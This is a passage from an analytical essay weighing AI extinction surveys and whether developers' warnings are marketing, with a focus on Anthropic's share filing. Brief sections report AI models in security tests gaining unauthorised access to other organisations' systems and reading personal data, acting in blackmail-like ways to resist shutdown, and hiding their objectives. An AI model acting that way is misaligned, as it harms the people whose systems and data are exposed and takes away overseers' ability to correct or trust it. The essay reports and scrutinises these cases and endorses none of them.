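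However, the medians exaggerate this effect. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that people like round numbers and hardly anyone answers 7%. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median was 5%. On the question about control, 51% did, so the median was 10%. A difference of four percentage points between the groups doubled the median. Mowshowitz thinks about 8% would describe the middle of the answers better than either number.

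A survey can avoid van Erven's complaint by asking about each danger separately, as Saeri and colleagues did, but then it gives no figure for the total risk.

Grace replied to van Erven that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. The 2023 survey also asked about deepfakes, biased hiring and inequality, and half of the respondents saw the questions about such risks before any mention of extinction. Van Erven worried that publicising the results could create a smokescreen. Even if he is right, the answers could still accurately reflect what researchers think.

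Dietterich objected mainly that, for some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher expects. He argued that people could use almost any answer to such a question to support alarming conclusions. This is a fair criticism of the question about long-run effects, because a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible can't say so in the answer. But the questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment referred only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and didn't require that assumption. Their median answers were just as high, and their mean answers were higher.

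Others distrust the survey because of who paid for it. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement, said some people in AI are uncomfortable with its influence over the field's agenda. Grace conceded that this criticism is "probably hard to head off", but said she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She also said funding for such work is easy to find, and much of it goes to paying respondents.

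The funding may well be part of why AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers about extinction. But it is a poor explanation of their answers, because the questions are public and anyone can check them for slanted wording or repeat the survey.

Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might well give lower probabilities of extinction, and they have studied AI's effects on society more than most respondents. But these conferences are small compared with NeurIPS, so including them would hardly change a median for the whole field. The omission matters more if someone presents the results as the opinion of everyone who studies AI.

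Combining extinction with disempowerment in a single question is a bigger problem, as Grace accepts. She chose the wording because she was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity. She now says there is some evidence that extinction makes up only a small part of the answers, since several respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. News coverage in January 2024 hid this possibility, with headlines that Scientific American describes as variations on a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity".

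Other answers in the survey depended even more on the wording. The 2047 date in respondents' combined forecast was for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The date for every *occupation* was 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also asked some people for the probability that machines could do every task by a given year, and others for the year in which that probability would reach a given level. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17.

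The extinction medians look steady by comparison, since every wording of the question produced either 5% or 10%. But this may be partly because people tend to favor those two numbers.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might write "5%" without meaning one chance in twenty. The Forecasting Research Institute found evidence of this during a project on long-term risks, introduced in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It first asked 912 American college graduates for percentages. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to give odds instead, by filling in the X in "1 in X".

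Before giving their odds, participants saw ten examples of other probabilities, including the 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

| Event before 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
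| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimated chance of extinction by AI was 600,000 times lower when participants gave odds instead of percentages. Their odds were a hundred times lower than a person's chance of being killed by lightning, while their percentages were thousands of times higher.

A percentage sign may make people think of familiar percentages. The ones they see every day, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election, are mostly between 5% and 95%, while they see long odds in connection with lotteries. People also generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", though the two are equal, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may therefore be satisfied with 2%, but find "1 in 50" far too alarming and choose much longer odds.

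The experiment can't show how much of the change came from the odds format, because the institute added the examples at the same time. Someone who has just read about lightning deaths and future presidents may assume the answer should be similarly tiny. Commenters on the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving the same examples as percentages, or by asking for odds after more ordinary examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

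It is also unclear which answers are more accurate. The odds given for extinction from any cause before 2100 were 1 in 15 million, which had to cover nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave a median of 1% for all causes and 0.38% for AI. They also answered in percentages, but they have much more practice with probabilities. The public's 2% may be too high, but 1 in 30 million is almost certainly too low.

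AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this affects the ESPAI much. One is that researchers who thought the chance was one in a million, and felt they had to write a whole number, would presumably write 0% or 1% rather than anything higher. The institute's own survey weakens this argument, because its participants gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and then gave odds of one in millions.

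Grace's next argument is better. Many researchers gave 10%, 20% or more, and it would be odd if they meant what they wrote while those who wrote 5% really meant a chance close to zero. She adds that if careful thought led people towards tiny numbers, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower answers, but they gave similar or slightly higher ones. That comparison is only moderately strong evidence, because people who find a danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it.

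Nobody knows how AI researchers would have answered if AI Impacts had asked for odds. An employee of the institute guessed, in a personal capacity, that asking for odds would affect experts less than the public because most experts already had opinions on the subject. That may be true of the institute's experts, but many ESPAI respondents had barely thought about the subject. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds reduced researchers' estimates only a thousandfold, a median of 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

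AI researchers use probabilities in their work, so they are probably less easily swayed than the public. But their answers about tasks and occupations show that they can be inconsistent too. Their answers below 10% are therefore hard to interpret, and the median depends heavily on those low answers.

Low answers affect the mean much less than the median. On the general question about AI advances, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%. Even if they had all written 5% but meant zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean only from about 16% to 13.5%. The mean would be close to zero only if the researchers who wrote 20% or 50% also meant a tiny probability.

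### Honest answers and quick guesses

Hardly anyone gains money by exaggerating the danger in the ESPAI. The published results don't link answers to names, so a high number can't make a respondent's employer look powerful, and the $50 payment didn't depend on the answers. A few people may have inflated their answers to influence policy, but the median was the same among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, which suggests that this had little effect.

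Respondents can answer honestly but hastily. The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many topics, and respondents don't have to defend their predictions. Dietterich doubts that most of them carry out a careful risk analysis, and he would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit. A contributor to the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* defends the survey by saying that AI Impacts was trying to reach experts in machine learning, who aren't necessarily experts on its risks.

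Grace's best evidence against non-response bias is that respondents who could barely remember discussing the subject still gave a median of 5%. Worry about AI probably wasn't why they took part, but they also can't have had much basis for choosing 5% over 1% or 15%.

Mowshowitz finds other signs that respondents had no single future in mind. They gave a median of 20% to a roughly neutral outcome from machines that can do everything better than people, which he thinks makes no sense. They also ranked deepfakes first among the scenarios that deserved concern. He suggests that they may have imagined machines better than people at everything for some questions and today's AI for others. A roughly neutral outcome makes more sense than he says, since great benefits and great harms might balance out. But his explanation fits the strange gap between the dates respondents gave for tasks and for occupations.

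### How much the answers can support

Grace sees the survey's main value as disproving the reassuring claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Even if everyone who didn't answer had said 0%, nearly 1,600 published AI researchers would still have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

On that assumption, they would be only 9% of the people AI Impacts reached, compared with 58% of those who answered. The true share is probably much closer to 58%, because there is little sign of a large bias. Most respondents don't treat the risk as zero, and concern about it is clearly widespread in the field.

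The survey can't show how likely AI is to cause extinction. Inviting more researchers would measure the median opinion more precisely, but that opinion could still be wrong. Grace calls the answers rough estimates and thinks they are a reason to study the danger urgently, but not to act on the exact numbers.

The survey answers also don't show how firmly researchers hold their estimates. Someone who has argued about AI risk for years and someone who picked a number in a few seconds can both answer 5%, but the second person might change it to 1% after one conversation.

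## Could the warnings be marketing?

Talk of extinction brings AI companies some commercial benefits, but there is little evidence that anyone made up the danger to sell AI. The suspicion is understandable because Hubinger and Amodei speak under their own names, unlike the ESPAI's respondents, and their company was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans.

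People who call the warnings marketing make at least four different accusations, and one of them doesn't require anybody to be lying.

### Four versions of the charge

The most familiar accusation is that warnings about AI's dangers advertise its power. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could cause extinction.

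Other critics accuse the companies of drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. The journalist Tenbarge (2026) writes in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* that the biggest AI companies love to push the idea that it will, while everyone else suffers from AI's pollution, disinformation and fake nude pictures of real people.

Tenbarge also calls apocalyptic predictions a "tried-and-true" way to influence regulation. Alexander considers this accusation the most popular of all. The usual version is that large companies spread fear so that governments will trust only a few well-connected firms with powerful AI and ban everyone else. This would be regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are supposed to restrain.

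In the mildest version of the argument, the speakers are sincere, but investors and journalists reward them for what they say. Serazio considers the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that these men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He thinks the public should challenge the framing rather than argue over probabilities.

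Critics often call such warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", according to Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). Suppose a company sells a lie detector that doesn't work, and a campaigner warns that it will abolish privacy. The campaigner gives the company free advertising by accepting its claim that the machine can read minds.

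The word fits only if the claims are inflated, so anyone who applies it to AI has to show that they are. Seymour tries to show this by arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that researchers slip from describing a system *as if* it wanted something to treating the want as a real cause. But a system doesn't need an inner life to do damage. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, which is roughly what Seymour would expect, yet one of them took over an administrator's account and read someone's personal information.

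Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, often appears in lists of these critics, but he was objecting to predictions about jobs, not extinction. In June 2026 he called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and said that chief executives who make such claims have a "God complex", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). He thought the predictions were making it harder for the industry to hire, which would make them bad marketing if he is right. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down.

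The four versions lead to different expectations.

| Version | Who should warn | When | In what words | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger advertises power | Companies with AI to sell | When they need money or customers | Praise for the power of their own products | Less than they gain in sales |
| Extinction distracts from present harms | Companies under criticism | When that criticism grows | Little about present harms | Less than the criticism would cost |
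| Fear keeps rivals out | Established companies | While governments are drafting rules | Demands for rules that small firms can't meet | Rules that the companies can easily afford |
| Sincere speakers get rewarded | Anyone who is worried, including outsiders | At any time, but with more attention when a lot of money is at stake | Whatever they believe, even if it embarrasses their employer | Sometimes a high one |

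### Timing and investors

The timing looks suspicious. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Anthropic published the full filing seven weeks later.

Investors seemed untroubled by the warnings. Two days after the resignation, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported that the potential for an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish" for AI companies in the short term. Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, told her that if models are that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, whether they want to or not. He also thought the attention was useful: "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." (An IPO, or initial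 public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and a roadshow is the series of meetings at which it courts investors.)

A chance of human extinction doesn't lower an AI company's value to investors. If AI kills everyone, shares in Anthropic and shares in a soft-drinks company will be equally worthless, so an investor choosing between them can ignore that possibility and consider only the futures in which people survive. In those futures, a company that can build AI that powerful may be very rich.

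Investors may have more reason to worry about smaller AI disasters than about extinction, because a smaller disaster would hurt the company responsible far more than other listed companies. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Peck he was much less worried about the end of humanity than about something like CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which wiped out a good part of that company's market value. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* likewise calls misbehaving AI "a real investment risk", because it could bring lawsuits and tighter regulation.

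This supports the claim that the warnings do little harm with investors, but only weakly supports the claim that they attract money. When Peck asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether he cared about an AI apocalypse, he said "No", and added that the question doesn't usually come up in meetings. If investors rarely discuss the warnings, the warnings probably don't attract much money. The investor Paul Kedrosky told her that opinions were "all over the map", and that some feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's shares.

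The timing is weak evidence too. Hinton left Google in 2023, Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, all before Anthropic submitted its draft. Serazio himself points out that the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Musk and others signed in March 2023, came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Almost any warning would look well timed for a company that raises so much, because it is nearly always about to seek more money.

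A publicity campaign in September would also have been legally risky, because American securities law restricts how a company may promote its shares while an offering is pending. Anthropic's June announcement was only a few sentences long and stated that it was "not an offer to sell securities". A company that careful is unlikely to have planned a burst of posts on X about AI killing all humans.

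### Who gives the warnings

In his essay, Alexander argues that the warnings aren't marketing because independent experts are just as worried as company employees, company leaders had the same fears before they had companies, and a plot to use the warnings as marketing would be "incredibly dumb".

His first reply rests on the 2024 ESPAI, in which more than half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and on Hinton and Bengio, who campaign about the danger without working for a major AI company. The survey shows that the worry extends well beyond the companies. Suppose that 30 of every 100 respondents worked for AI companies (an invented figure) and that all 30 gave at least 10%. For the total to pass 50, more than 20 of the other 70 must have done so as well. The survey doesn't show that respondents inside and outside the companies are equally worried,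 because the result he quotes combines them.

Academics aren't fully independent, since AI companies fund some of their research and hire their students. Professors also seem more important if their field might end the world. Even so, these motives are much weaker than a financial stake in Anthropic, and they can't easily explain estimates that respondents gave in private.

If danger sells AI, we would also expect most people who sell AI to talk about the danger. Many of them play it down instead. LeCun, whose company Alexander values at $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. All four had large financial stakes in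 AI in the years that followed, and none of them advertised it as dangerous.

Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing can reply that Microsoft and Amazon were already rich, while a start-up needs a dramatic story to raise its first billion. Sam Altman's record fits this fairly well. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that people would build some great companies first. In November 2023, when OpenAI was famous and had plenty of customers, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. He may have exaggerated his fear when it was useful, or he may have changed his mind. But if he chose his words for business reasons, he evidently thought reassurance was better for an established company. That makes it harder to explain why Anthropic, with billions in revenue, would still be using fear.

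Alexander documents at length that Amodei was talking about the danger years before Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent his fear for the share offering. He could still be aware that this long-held belief has become profitable.

### What a sales pitch would say

The wording of the September posts makes it hard to see them as deliberate advertising. Coxon said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and said the risk from existing models was low. A company that wanted to profit from fear would do better to say that its current product was extremely powerful and that only its own engineers knew how to control it.

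Anthropic's corporate message was much closer to that. The company responded to the resignation by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Seymour describes Hubinger's post as "officially sanctioned, even approved", but Hubinger offered the number as his personal estimate, and the company talked about its safety measures instead.

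The industry's paid advertising is more revealing, because the companies choose every word of it. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. In the ones he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. This counts against his own thesis, at least for ordinary customers. If advertisers thought that talk of extinction would sell software, they would presumably have used it. But a company might want to seem formidable to investors even if it wants to seem harmless to customers.

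The inference that a dangerous AI must be useful is also weaker than Serazio's joke suggests. It works best for misuse, since a model that can help a terrorist design a virus can probably help a drug company too. It works badly for loss of control, which Coxon and Hubinger fear most, because a business that hands its email to an AI wants it to follow instructions. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors about models behaving in ways that resembled blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down, and few managers would see that as a reason to give an AI their email.

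Editors at the technology site TechCrunch disagreed in September about whether the warnings are marketing, according to *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Kirsten Korosec suggested that stories of models escaping their limits can be an unintended display of ability, since nobody would worry about a weak model getting loose, and that investors may value a company more highly the more dangerous its models seem. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents didn't look like packaged publicity and instead gave the impression that the companies hadn't fully mastered their own models.

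Amodei's answer to the charge is less persuasive than Alexander's. In a Bloomberg interview in June, where he was mostly defending his predictions about jobs, he said that he talks about possible solutions in every interview, and that three-second clips on social media make people think it is all a stunt. The News International quotes him as adding that "no doom is coming, but this is something we should see coming". Offering solutions doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because people who use fear to sell a product usually present it as the solution. "No doom is coming" also fits poorly with his own estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

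### Distraction from present harms

Amodei and Anthropic also warn publicly about harms other than extinction, which they would be unlikely to do if they talked about extinction to hide the harm AI does now. In June Amodei told ABC News that AI could bring 10% to 20% unemployment and displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in fields such as coding, finance and law. Anthropic also discusses cyberattacks, misinformation and the concentration of wealth and power in its share filing.

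The accusation is more convincing as a claim about the warnings' effects. Anthony Ha, another of the TechCrunch editors, warned that talk of superintelligence and extinction can easily take up all the attention, so that people overlook job losses and data centres' energy use. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on individual readers, but Ha's worry is about public debate as a whole.

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and has made people unfamiliar with it more likely to accept its mistakes. On this view, exaggeration adds to present harms as well as hiding them. That is a reasonable worry about boasts of superhuman accuracy, but it applies much less to a warning that developers can't make their systems do what they want, because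 such a warning ought to make a hospital more cautious.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture is common enough in other industries to take seriously here, and Anthropic's position on slowing down partly fits it. Amodei has called on companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate a slowdown in AI progress. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that Anthropic won't do most of this alone and wants the whole industry to take part. A company near the front would benefit if the competitors behind it had to slow down at the same time.

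But a company that sincerely feared the race would take the same position, because if it slowed down alone, its rivals would overtake it and the danger would remain. Calling for everybody to slow down together therefore doesn't show whether a company is frightened or cynical. Its lobbying on specific laws is better evidence.

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most expensive models. Small firms couldn't have afforded to train such models, so the bill would have bound mainly the companies accused of seeking regulation. The governor vetoed it.

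Critics of Anthropic make a similar complaint. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, they accuse the company of publicly supporting strong oversight while opposing independent agencies, whistleblower protection and enforcement before harm occurs. They also say that Jack Clark, one of its founders, falsely claimed that RAISE, a proposed law, would hurt small companies. If these accusations are right, Anthropic has not been fully candid, but it was resisting strict rules by arguing that they would hurt small companies, which is nearly the opposite of frightening legislators into banning everyone else.

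A subtler kind of regulatory capture is still possible. A company that expects some regulation might use its reputation for caution to get a mild version that it already complies with. The accusations on the forum fit that strategy quite well. The strategy would explain why a company cultivates a responsible image, but not why an employee would announce that the company has no plan for superintelligence.

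### What the warnings may have cost

Companies also can't easily control how people respond to fear. The magazine Current Affairs responded to such warnings with an article titled *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. The warnings didn't create all of the distrust and support for a halt that Quinnipiac's poll found, but they gave the industry's critics a good argument that they can make by quoting its own staff.

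The warnings may also help people who sue AI companies. In a negligence case, a company can often defend itself by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That argument is difficult to make if the company's head of alignment research has told 40 million viewers that AI could kill everyone.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how expensive a reputation for caution can be, although it wasn't about extinction. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

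Nobody has shown that the warnings reduced sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter that included Coxon's resignation. Growth had been faster before, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to strong competition and some unpopular models. The quarter ended only three weeks after the resignation, so these figures could hardly have shown any resulting loss or surge of customers.

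### What Anthropic told its investors

Until 2026, Anthropic could discuss extinction in essays and interviews at little legal risk. The State of AI, a news site, called this "an unusually cheap thing" to discuss and pointed out that the share filing would be different. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that misstates or omits an important fact. They can sue the company even if the mistake was honest, and can also sue its directors, the people who signed the document and the banks that sell the shares.

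In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that it acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization". It also warns that:

- increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention";
- models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline";
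- Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work;
- a catastrophe could be so large that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover it.

Journalists emphasized the length of these warnings. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's takes up 38 of more than 250. Mills counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when Meta went public. But most of Anthropic's risk section is about ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computers. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, also had a long risk section, at 50,400 words.

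Shareholders could sue Anthropic if it left out a danger that later ruined them, but nobody would have much of a case if it listed a danger that never materialised. Lawyers therefore list nearly everything, so a risk can appear in a filing even if the company's executives consider it remote. The filing also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents, so it isn't an official finding that AI is dangerous.

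Some of the filing's statements are harder to dismiss as lawyers' caution. One is that people inside Anthropic worry about existential risk. This is a claim about the present, and it would be false if the worry were only a public pose. The filing also describes break-ins during security tests, which had already happened. American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, so Anthropic had good reason to report the break-ins accurately. The filing is therefore decent evidence that some of Anthropic's staff are worried, but it can't show how many are or how high they think the risk is.

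If danger attracted investors, a company should emphasize it most in the document it writes for them. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem and plays the danger down "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible while still claiming a great mission. Mills calls the same pages the wildest risk factors in history. Both can be right, since Mills is comparing the filing with those of other companies and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. The filing's wording, "could pose" risks, is far milder than Hubinger's "more than 10%".

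The founders' letter to shareholders, which has a freer style, comes closer to Serazio's description. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," they write, and "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". They say they founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. As Ortutay observes, the company presents the share offering as a step towards reducing the risks. Danger is therefore part of the pitch, but the founders are promoting a cautious company in a dangerous field, which is different from warning that its own product may kill people.

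### Believed and useful

Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and this makes his argument stronger. A company that makes flu vaccines has a financial interest in telling people that flu can kill them. Flu does kill people, and the company's profit from the warning doesn't refute it. Its scientists may believe the warning even if the company publishes it only to make money.

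Even if every researcher is honest and nobody coordinates, the public will hear more about all-powerful AI than it would from a random sample of informed people. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work at Anthropic than people who think it is overrated. Investors put money into companies whose staff expect AI to become enormously powerful, and journalists would rather quote a researcher on extinction than on faulty software updates.

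The evidence counts heavily against a deliberate campaign to advertise AI by threatening extinction, and against a plot to hide present harms. It also counts against the cruder theory about regulation, although Anthropic may well use its reputation for caution to get rules that suit it. The remaining claim is that sincere warnings can be good for business, and that this affects which warnings people hear. This claim is modest and hard to test, because it is compatible with almost anything a worried researcher might say. It is also no reason to think that Hubinger's estimate is too high.

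## What shows whether the speakers mean what they say?

Most of the researchers who warned in September that AI could kill everyone probably meant it. The evidence is strongest for people who gave up money to speak, or who worried about AI long before it could make them rich. It is weaker for executives who now own billions of dollars in AI company shares.

This section counts a speaker as sincere if they believe there is a serious chance of AI killing everyone. Someone who privately thinks the chance is 3% but says 10% is sincere about the danger but exaggerates its size, and almost nothing in a person's behaviour can reveal that exaggeration.

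### How an act can be evidence of belief

An act is evidence that someone believes what they say only if a sincere person would be more likely to do it than an insincere one. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or pretending, then learns that the speaker has quit her job and forfeited her shares. Suppose 6 in 100 sincere people in her position would do this, but only 2 in 100 pretenders. Among 100 sincere people and 100 pretenders, eight would do it, six of them sincere, so the listener should now be 75% confident that the speaker means what she says.

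The general rule uses odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × P(act | sincere) ÷ P(act | insincere)

In the example, the odds that she is sincere start at 1 to 1. The act is three times as probable if she is sincere as if she is not, so the odds become 3 to 1. The next table applies the rule to three acts, again with invented numbers.

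| Act | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quits and forfeits shares | 6% | 2% | 75% |
| Repeats the warning when a journalist asks | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Buys more shares in the company | 10% | 20% | 33% |

An act isn't evidence that speakers mean what they say if people who were pretending would do it just as readily. Quitting a job is good evidence, even though few people in either group do it, because sincere speakers are much more likely to quit than pretenders are.

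People who start with different opinions can reasonably end with different ones. A cynic who begins 10% confident that she means what she says has odds of 1 to 9, and the resignation raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second act that is equally strong evidence would take the first listener from 75% to 90%, but only if it adds something new. An interview in which she explains why she resigned doesn't count as a second act.

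Forfeiting shares is a costly signal, meaning that it would be expensive for someone who didn't hold the belief. It is less of a sacrifice for someone who does, because a researcher who thinks there is a good chance that nobody will be alive in 2035 has less reason to save for retirement than one who only pretends to think so.

### Warnings from before the money

Amodei talked about the dangers of AI before he had any AI products to sell. Alexander traces Amodei's concern about superintelligence destroying humanity to a conversation on 27 October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, was discussing the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with four others, including the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

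Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, shows that Amodei took the subject seriously but was often the sceptic. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, and later covers the world with smiley faces because these satisfy its goal more efficiently. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make some mistake about how the world works, and so never become a threat. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, he also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. He gave no probability of extinction.

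The 2013 conversation is good evidence that Amodei's interest in the danger is real, because a biophysicist had little to gain by spending a day on it. It is no evidence that he already thought the risk was near 25%. He may have become more worried as AI improved, as an honest sceptic would. But he also became rich during those years, and we can't tell from the transcript how much that affected his opinions.

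By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a talk with him that July, describes him as a machine-learning researcher concerned about AI risk. He thought the most valuable safety research would also help with existing problems. On a podcast the same month, he discussed his fear of an arms race in which companies neglected safety.

Private discussions inside OpenAI are stronger evidence of sincerity. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" race, perhaps through a coalition of AI labs. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Publicity is an unlikely motive for pressing colleagues to accept a plan that might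 slow the company down, since the public knew nothing about it. However, the account depends on what Hedley remembered years later.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, talked about AI risk when doing so could make him look foolish. He told TIME that he used to bring up how soon human-level AI might arrive, and its risks, to see how people reacted, because many found such ideas "completely bonkers". In a 2011 interview he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and ranked AI as his number one existential risk for the century. He had a commercial interest in AI by then, but a warning about extinction is unlikely to have attracted most investors in 2011.

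Sam Altman's early statements are harder to interpret. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against him and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

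Altman wrote this in a private email to Musk, and private statements are usually more credible. But he was also proposing a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit structure and "startup-like compensation" for its staff, as the fuller copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows. Musk was already famous for fearing AI, so anyone who wanted his support had a reason to mention the danger, whether or not they believed in it. The email also doesn't mention extinction. The blog post is somewhat better evidence because Altman wrote it for the public, but he changed his tone after OpenAI succeeded.

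### What people gave up

Coxon's resignation is a fairly strong sign that his fear is sincere, because he left before his Anthropic shares vested. Employees there must work for at least six months before they gain a permanent right to any shares, and Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been there for only four. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) mentions three years, but that is his total at Anthropic and OpenAI. If he had worked for another two months, he could have kept the shares from all six, so someone who was pretending to be afraid would have had a strong reason to wait.

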